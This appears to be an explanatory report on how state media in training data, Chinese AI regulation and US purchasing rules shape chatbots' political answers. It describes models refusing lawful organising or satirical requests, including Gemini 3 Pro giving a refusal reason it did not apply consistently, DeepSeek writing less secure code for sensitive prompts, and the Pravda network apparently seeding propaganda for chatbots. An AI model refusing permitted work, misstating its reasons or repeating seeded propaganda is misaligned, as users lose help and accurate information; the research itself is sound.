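In the first study, the team compared two collections of state-coordinated articles with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

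The researchers looked for shared sequences of five words and scored the overlap from 0 to 1, counting a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants then read a sample of pairs to check the threshold. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The state therefore wrote an unusually large part of the available text about Xi.

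For comparison, the team ran the same test with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, and only 0.13% of the documents matched. State-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as text from Wikipedia. The team also gives a figure of 41 times, but that excludes copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked every known state outlet would leave most of this text in the training data. The ten sites with the most matches included the state news agency Xinhua, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most of the documents shared only a passage with an official article. Waight and colleagues think the matches probably arise mainly because standard official language has spread across the Chinese web.

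In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did count by website, searching two large web collections for pages from state media. They built an open dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages. By this count, state media supply 0.2% of Chinese pages and 1.0% of Russian ones. The Chinese figure is much lower than the other team's 1.64%, at least partly because it leaves out copies on other sites, though the two teams also searched different collections.

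State media matter much more in languages with little other text online. The table shows some of the languages with the highest shares. "Controlled" means a government controls the outlet's editorial decisions. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled pages as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
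| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

State-controlled media in a language can come from a government that doesn't rule the language's speakers. For example, Voice of America and other American government broadcasters publish in many languages, and the classification has counted them as state-controlled since 2025.

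In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, all state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The sharpest change came in 2024, when many independent public broadcasters appear to have blocked the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise in controlled outlets' share of state media pages, from 33% to 82%.

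Independent publishers have good reasons to stop AI companies from taking their work without payment, but governments that want to spread a message don't, and state outlets often have no paywall. When independent publishers withdraw their work, state outlets make up a larger share of the news available for training, even if they publish nothing extra.

### Whether commercial models learned it

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues instead tested whether the companies' models could reproduce such text. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, compared its continuation with the real ending, and counted a near copy as memorised.

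The five models tested completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. These rates are low because models can recite very little of the text they learn from. Earlier researchers estimated that one model with 6 billion parameters could recite about 1% of its training text.

The team also checked whether the models completed slogans just because their endings were easy to guess, and found that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. The models could still have learned the slogans from pages other than news articles, so the team tested random three-sentence passages from scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of them. This is good evidence that the companies trained on state-coordinated text, but a model can reproduce such text without favoring its views in other answers.

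### What the text does to a model's answers

The third study tested whether state-coordinated text changes a model's answers. The best test would be to train a large model from scratch with and without that text, but this would cost far too much. The team instead gave additional pretraining to the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which they chose partly because it had been trained on very little Chinese text. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. The team then gave all the copies, including one with no added Chinese text, the same post-training in English.

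The team asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the version with no added text. The win rate is the share of questions on which the retrained version gave the more favourable answer:

win rate = questions with a more favourable answer ÷ all questions

A win rate of 50% would mean no overall change. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the win rate was almost 80%, or roughly 115 of the 144 questions. The other two kinds of text also raised it, but by less. Scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled media and covered similar subjects, so the gap between them suggests that the wording of the scripts had an effect of its own.

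The answers to one question, whether China is an autocracy, show how large the change could be. The original version's answer was yes. The answer from the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles was that China is not an autocracy but a democracy. The answer from the version trained on the same amount of ordinary web text was still yes, even though its win rate had also risen.

Adding Chinese text also affected answers in other languages, including English. The effect was larger in languages that share characters with simplified Chinese, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese. A government's text could therefore influence the answers given to people it doesn't rule, though less strongly.

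The experiment probably overstates what happens in commercial training. Text that comes late in training influences a model more, and here the scripted articles came after almost everything else. A commercial developer mixes such articles with trillions of other words. The win rate also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so it could reach 100% even if every answer changed only very slightly. The team got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but says it doesn't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

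### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The team asked it the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in.

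On questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time on average. On other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing.

Comparing one model's answers to the same question in different languages keeps the developer and the weights constant, so a general political leaning by the developer can't explain the gap. The questions about other subjects also make it unlikely that the model is simply more positive in Chinese, or that translation makes Chinese answers sound kinder.

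But there are two other possible explanations. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, even without government influence, and developers may post-train their models less thoroughly in Chinese than in English. The Llama experiment is some evidence against the first explanation, since scripted news had more effect than ordinary Chinese text. It isn't conclusive, because censorship has also shaped the ordinary text, and nobody has a large sample of what Chinese people would have written without it.

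The team then used AI judges to compare more models. The judges chose the Chinese-language answer about China as more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese. Friendly official coverage of those governments could explain this more easily than national pride among Chinese writers.

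The method cannot detect a slant that a model shows in every language. DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow China's rules on model output, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

In the fifth study, the team replaced its own questions with 822 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. Commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team also sampled political requests to see how people use ChatGPT for Chinese politics. Users asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, in half of these requests, and asked for information or an opinion in only 30%. Slanted text can therefore reach people who never asked a chatbot anything, such as colleagues who read the document.

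### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries outside China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. Government control of the media there should affect a large part of all text in the language. Spanish would not work because one government's articles would mix with those of many others.

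The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the answers with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press was, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two languages gave the more favourable answer about equally often, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical.

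This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from freer ones in many other ways. For example, some are poorer and have less text online. The pattern didn't appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so those languages don't make a model's answers more favorable to governments in general. The pattern mostly held when the team compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of press freedom.

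Each of the six studies has a gap that another partly fills. The search of CulturaX found state-coordinated text in a common dataset, but OpenAI and Anthropic may not have used it. The memorisation test shows that their models learned such text, but not that it changed their answers. The Llama experiment shows that training on this text can change a model's answers, though it used a small model and an unusual training order. The comparisons between languages find the expected slant in commercial models but can't prove where it came from. Waight and colleagues argue that media control best explains all six results. That seems right, though it is still unknown how much media control affects any commercial model.

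The main tests used answers collected between November 2023 and February 2025 from models that are now old, but the team has since repeated its work on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports that the pattern across countries also appeared in GPT-5.5, this time with 38 countries. Messing, one of the team, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in current models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match. Every newer model they tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models reproduced far more of the state phrases. These repeats haven't been peer reviewed or run by an independent team, but they make it unlikely that the original result was limited to early models.

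Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and wrote many of them before chatbots were popular. The researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models, but they expect some to try now that the effect is known. They think an institution will have the most influence if it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in the same words, and writes in a language that has little other text and that few people use elsewhere. In a smaller study, they found signs of a similar effect outside propaganda, with public health authorities influencing models' answers about vaccine schedules.

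### The Pravda network

The best-known case of apparently deliberate seeding comes from Russia. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations that counted more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Almost everything on the sites is republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming", after large language models. They infer the network's purpose from its behavior, since nobody has published instructions from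 its operators.

The evidence on whether it works is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. Bergmanis and colleagues report that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites (UTS, 2025). PULSE-Z quotes an article in which the researchers say most of those references were there to debunk the claim.

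Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have written little. In their view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site because it can find hardly anything else. They argue that a user would get results like NewsGuard's only by asking about an obscure subject in specific terms, and only if the chatbot lacked protections against doubtful sources.

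The two results can both be true. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was already known to have spread, which helps find failures but is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter them. Alyukov and colleagues asked only 13 questions, so their 5% could change a lot with a different selection. Riddle argues that the findings are compatible because propaganda works best where few other sources exist. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target these data voids on purpose. So even when a void explains why a false claim gets through, someone may have exploited it deliberately.

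Neither test can show that the network's articles changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a link to a Pravda site probably comes from such a search. This matters because a company can block a website from its search results in a day, but removing what a model has already learned is much harder.

Li and colleagues tested this search route by giving four models state media articles to read before answering questions about which country owns a disputed territory. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claim, and English articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Giving the models articles from every country with a claim made their answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may weigh their sources better.

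If the data-void explanation is right, foreign propaganda about a well-reported war should have little effect on models, because so many other people have written about the war. A government could have more influence over what models say about its own country. Few foreign reporters would write about a new irrigation policy in Turkmenistan, and domestic reporters can't freely criticise it. The government can create a data void by censoring other coverage, then fill it with its own articles, without needing a secret network of websites.

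### Filtering Russian text for TildeOpen

A developer can remove state propaganda from the data before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues describe two filters, the first of which blocked websites on lists of known disinformation sources, including Russian state outlets that the European Union has banned. They regard this as a legal duty, not an editorial choice.

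They still found a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. So they used software to sort the text into 200 groups by subject, and removed every group whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This second filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Their justification is similar to Waight and colleagues' argument about China. Russians can go to prison for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and the law also restricts what they can say about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects is therefore much more likely to support the government than people's real opinions would suggest. A developer who uses all of it isn't being neutral, because the Russian state has already removed many of the opposing views.

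However, the second filter selected text by subject, not viewpoint. It would also remove an exiled journalist's report on the war, a historian's work on Stalin's prison camps or a gay Russian's account of his life if the software put them in the wrong group. Those writers took risks to publish what the state wanted to suppress, and the filter could help suppress it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from online forums.

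The choice of language was political too. Tilde applied the subject filter only to Russian, reasoning that people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. Those languages include Hungarian, Serbian and Turkish, and according to Li and colleagues' figures, nearly all the state media pages from Hungary, Serbia and Turkey come from controlled outlets. There is a case for treating these countries differently, because they also have private media and don't punish dissent about the war in Ukraine as Russia does. But Tilde had to decide how much state control justifies filtering, and a developer in another country might decide differently.

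It isn't known whether the filter worked. Tilde's researchers did not test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda. Training the whole model twice, with and without the removed documents, would have cost too much. A cheaper test would be to repeat the Llama experiment in Russian by training one copy of a small model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, then asking both about the war.

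Another option is to remove text that closely matches known government scripts, as Waight and colleagues' method would allow. This would keep a dissident's essay on the same subject in the training data. But it would work only where researchers had already collected the scripts, and it couldn't restore what censors had kept people from publishing.

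## How China's rules shape what its models say and refuse

Tilde chose which Russian text to leave out, but developers in China must show the government that a model gives acceptable answers before they can offer it to the public. This requirement gives the Chinese state much more direct influence than scripted news does when it happens to reach a foreign company's training data. If an official in Beijing cites a registered chatbot's support for a policy, that chatbot has already had to pass a political test set by the official's own government.

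### From the law to the answer

China regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media. The government sets the limits, companies enforce them, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. The government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in the summer of 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

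Pan and Xu describe the political parts of China's rules on generative AI in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before launch.

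No engineer can program "harming the nation's image" directly, so a technical standard turns the law into a test. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from a research institute in Bratislava, describes the current version, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025:

- The provider submits 2,000 test questions, which cover political content along with risks such as discrimination and breaches of intellectual property.
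- The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within the approved limits.
- It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions.
- The provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords.

A refusal therefore counts as a pass on a political question. The 5% limit should stop companies from refusing everything, but CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a company could ask mostly about cooking and algebra and pass with a model that won't explain how a foreign parliament works.

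The CAC reported that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS.

The regulator also runs its own tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank cited by Pan and Xu, specialised CAC teams audited models and looked closely at how often they gave "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. According to its public report, Baichuan, for example, stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, while the companies 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material.

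Those changes affected the training data and the filters. Companies reveal less about post-training, although under the Measures they are also expected to retrain models to prevent illegal content. CEIAS summarises one clue from the China Media Project, which got Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce the rules it applied to different questions. For China, these included focusing on the country's achievements and avoiding any negative statement. For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rule was to be "neutral and objective". A generally polite model would have produced the same rules for Belgium as for China, although a model's account of its own rules doesn't prove how its developer trained it.

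### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Four models were Chinese (Baichuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025), and the other five came from OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked each model the questions in up to 100 separate conversations, in random order.

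When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even with refusals excluded.

Some answers were completely wrong in one of three ways. A model might dispute the question, as when one replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. It might leave out the main point, as when one described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Or it might invent facts, as when one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

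The evidence on wrong answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, but the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was 8.3%, within the 6–10% range of the American models. Models also make things up for ordinary technical reasons.

Chinese models could differ from American ones without any pressure from the regulator, so Pan and Xu tested other explanations. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, the language of the question should matter most. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers were the cause, the gap should also appear on milder subjects. But it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which left out dissidents and repression. They also noticed that the version of ChatGLM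 they tested, which refused least, was released before the Measures took effect, though its more academic background could also explain the difference.

The researchers warn that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals. Censorship of the Chinese web is a particularly difficult alternative explanation to rule out, because censors have removed the same subjects from the training text that the Measures restrict. Missing text would more likely cause mistakes than refusals, but the researchers counted short replies such as "I don't know" as refusals. A comparison of two versions of the same model, one for customers in China and one for customers abroad, would be better evidence.

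Newer models often behave differently. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an October study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to current models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the government's position instead. Some also criticised it; when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited United Nations documentation. Counting refusals is therefore becoming a poor way to measure political control, because an answer that repeats the official line isn't counted as a refusal.

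### Why organising matters more than criticising

Earlier research by King, Pan and Roberts found that harsh criticism of the government could stay on Chinese social media, while censors were much more likely to remove posts that could help people act together. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow the same pattern.

The theory behind that line is that people are more willing to act together when they can see that others agree. Suppose 1,000 people in a city dislike a new pension rule, and each would sign a public petition only if at least 100 others had signed. If they all complain privately, nobody learns how many others agree, and nobody signs. A public appeal that already has 100 names could bring in the rest. But complaints can help rulers find corrupt officials and failing policies before people take to the streets.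 An authoritarian government therefore has reason to tolerate some criticism but to stop people from organising.

The same reasoning can apply to a pro-government rally. Its organisers would have a list of supporters and experience of bringing them together, which they could later use for another cause. A model would probably help with such a rally if its restrictions targeted only opposition, but often refuse if they targeted organising itself.

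Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen for help with lawful, nonviolent activity on 18 subjects, such as pension reform and the minimum wage. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, strike or boycott, and the rest for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities, cities in a foreign democracy or invented towns, with only the place names and the words for the government changed.

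The four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to give the same help when the city was Chinese and pointed the user to official channels. General caution doesn't explain this difference, because it would have led Kimi to refuse both requests.

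The table shows how often these models refused each kind of request in English, averaged over the three settings.

| Position on the government's policy | Research or writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes it | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help to organise people raised the refusal rate by about 27 percentage points on average, and asking for help to oppose the policy raised it by 15. The models refused to help organise supporters more often than they refused to help one person write against the government. Asking for help to organise something non-political, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 points, so the word "organise" explains little of the effect.

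The models still refused about 42% of the requests to criticise a policy alone, a broader pattern of refusal than the theory predicts. They could tell criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, the three models that always cooperated correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism as non-mobilising. The companies may be acting cautiously, because the regulator can punish them for a forbidden answer but has little reason to punish an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish this explanation from side effects of ordinary safety training or the influence of the training text, including state media.

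In Chinese, organising had almost the same effect, at about 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models often sent the user to official channels or gave help too heavily qualified to be of much use, rather than refusing outright. Such evasions made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals underestimates the restrictions that Chinese users face. Counting evasions as failures to help widened the gap again, but it remained smaller than in English.

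Comparing Chinese and American models gave much weaker evidence than changing only the place names in a request, which keeps the model and the task the same. Using a separate set of harmful political and non-political requests, the researchers estimated that the gap in refusals between the two countries' models was 18.4 points larger for the political ones. But about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least that large, and the result disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The work is a preprint, and AI reviewers classified most of the responses, although their classifications closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

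These high refusal rates may be compatible with Ozerov's finding that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse. He mainly asked questions about politics, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity. A company could allow its model to discuss a protest law and still stop it from helping anyone hold a protest.

### In the weights or in the service

A company can restrict a model through the service that hosts it, for example with keyword filters, a system prompt or software that ends a conversation. Pan and Xu observed that Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, sometimes told users to change the subject and then deleted the conversation. These controls run on the company's computers, so they do not apply when someone downloads an open model's weights and runs them on their own machine.

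Restrictions that a Chinese company trains into a model's weights are included in every copy. They can affect a foreign bank's assistant or a university's search tool long after the company has lost contact with that copy, and the people who use these products may not know which model they run on. A restriction the Chinese government demanded for its own citizens could limit what the bank's customers can learn, even though the government has no power over the bank.

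There is good evidence that some of DeepSeek's restrictions are in its models' weights. According to CEIAS, the study *R1dacted* ran DeepSeek-R1 locally and still found censorship. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models through American cloud companies, on servers mostly in the United States and with the cloud companies' content filters switched off. The models refused about a third of requests for material criticising restrictive governments, compared with 4% and 7% for freer ones. Those refusals can't have come from filters on DeepSeek's servers. But the restrictive governments included four besides China's, and some American models showed a similar gap, so the result doesn't establish that China's rules were the cause.

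The effects on foreign users can extend well beyond questions about China. CEIAS reports an experiment in which four models were asked 40 questions about each of 36 foreign countries, with Taiwan treated separately. In English, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 replaced much of the answer with Chinese government messaging in about a third of its responses on sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Across all four models and the ten most affected subjects, this happened in 24% of responses in English and 59% in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi started with Australia but soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

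A foreign ministry that used such a model to draft a briefing would probably notice the answer about Australia, but it might miss a subtler change, such as an omitted fact or an official Chinese term for Taiwan. The experiment was limited, because an AI model scored the answers and each model got each question only once per language. The researcher also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. Those companies may have added their own instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the cause was in the models' weights.

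Restrictions can affect even harmless requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect this was because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as Tibet. CEIAS reports that the increase was up to 50%. This may have been unintended, since training a model to avoid a subject might also affect its other work.

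Open weights let foreign users inspect a model and retrain it, which they can't do with a closed service. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen favoured the Chinese government less, though the original slant could still resurface. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States also generally reduced the slant. A foreign company can weaken these restrictions with little effort, but it has to know about them first, and it can't be sure it has removed them all.

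### American models and authoritarian leaders

In August 2026, several reports claimed that American models had begun to censor politics too. Aktuálně.cz's *Americké modely umělé inteligence cenzurují témata, odpovídají jako čínské chatboty* and a Czech summary of a Wall Street Journal report compared the American models' answers with those of censored Chinese chatbots. *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, described "Chinese-style censorship" without naming the research behind it.

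The details match the Oversight Board's July study. Meta funds the Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people can post, and was one of the companies the Board tested, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The August coverage mixed this study with the work by Waight and colleagues on state media in training data. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) had distinguished between the two in July. The Board asked its questions only in English and didn't examine training data, so its study can't show that propaganda caused the refusals.

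In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models on five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The requests included a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each of four leaders or institutions per place. The Board sent each request five times from Australia. On average the models refused 34% of these two kinds of request for the restrictive places and 14% for the freer ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as these eight show.

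| Model | Refused for freer places | Refused for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Several American models refused to criticize dictators more often than other leaders, though two refused nothing and GPT-5.2 treated both groups alike. Where models did treat the groups differently, the reasons in their refusals were misleading. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes refused to produce a flyer against Xi Jinping on the grounds that it didn't produce material attacking specific world leaders, yet it produced every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump and King Charles.

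Training doesn't seem to have made the models favor these governments. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick answered a question about whether to support a restrictive government or its leader, it advised against doing so, usually citing human rights. Across all the models, answers that advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country often mentioned the danger to the user. The models also refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get people to protest.

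That fits one of the explanations from Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who led the study. According to Aktuálně.cz, he says developers built in caution to protect users in countries where insulting a ruler can lead to prison, and paid too little attention to the inconsistent results. Anthropic replied that it works hard to make Claude even-handed, and OpenAI said its models should never avoid a subject just because it is sensitive.

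Local law alone can't explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places, although people in Taiwan can criticise their leaders freely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. The models may have learned that some subjects are sensitive, apparently including anything close to China.

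The main result depends on two kinds of request and ten places that the Board picked deliberately, and the companies have since released newer models. However, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with different requests and mostly newer American models. Those models refused 22.9% of the political requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies. The Chinese models' rate was 86.1%, and nobody has shown that a government asked for the American models' refusals.

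Researchers could test Suzor's explanation by adding to the same requests that the user lives in Brisbane and plans to hand out the flyers there. If the refusals protect users from arrest, they should become rarer. If they don't become rarer, the model is restricting an Australian's speech without making anyone safer.

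## How purchasing rules, owners and operators' instructions shape a model

The United States has no licensing system like China's, so an American official who dislikes a chatbot's answers can't keep it off the market. But the government can tell developers what it wants when it buys their models, and the owner of an AI company can have its model changed without asking anyone outside the company.

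### The American purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Woke" is an informal and usually critical term for left-wing views on race and gender. The first principle, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

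Under that last exception, a company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so it could sell the government a slanted model if it was open about the slant.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, 120 days to write guidance. Its director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The guidance requires agencies to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. Agencies should also add the principles to existing contracts where they can, no later than when they extend the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the director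 decides otherwise.

Agencies must ask each vendor for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. They can also ask for the system prompt, the types of answer the filters block and the results of bias tests. Another optional question covers what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the American federal government. An honest answer could reveal restrictions that China's regulator required. The list of questions doesn't cover changes made for the federal government.

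In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* turned the guidance into a contract clause. By default, a contractor's system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for bias and correct, at its own expense, any bias the government finds to be serious and systematic, adjusting the model if necessary. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the company's performance history or end the contract.

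This clause goes further than the order, which targets judgments that a developer builds in on purpose and doesn't disclose. The clause covers any systematic bias, even if it is unintended or disclosed.

These documents create duties for developers but don't show that anyone has changed a model to meet them. Researchers could look for a change by asking model versions from before and after March 2026 the same questions. If answers shifted on subjects the order names, such as unconscious bias, but not on other political subjects, that would suggest the order caused the shift. The evidence would be stronger if answers from the models of companies that don't sell to the government hadn't shifted in the same way.

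A change made for one customer could also reach everyone else. Ball and Hackemann warn that companies may apply the strictest government's rules to all their users, because making a separate version for each market is expensive. They are writing about national markets, but the same could happen with a large customer. Some companies already make special versions for the government, so this isn't inevitable.

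### Who decides what is neutral

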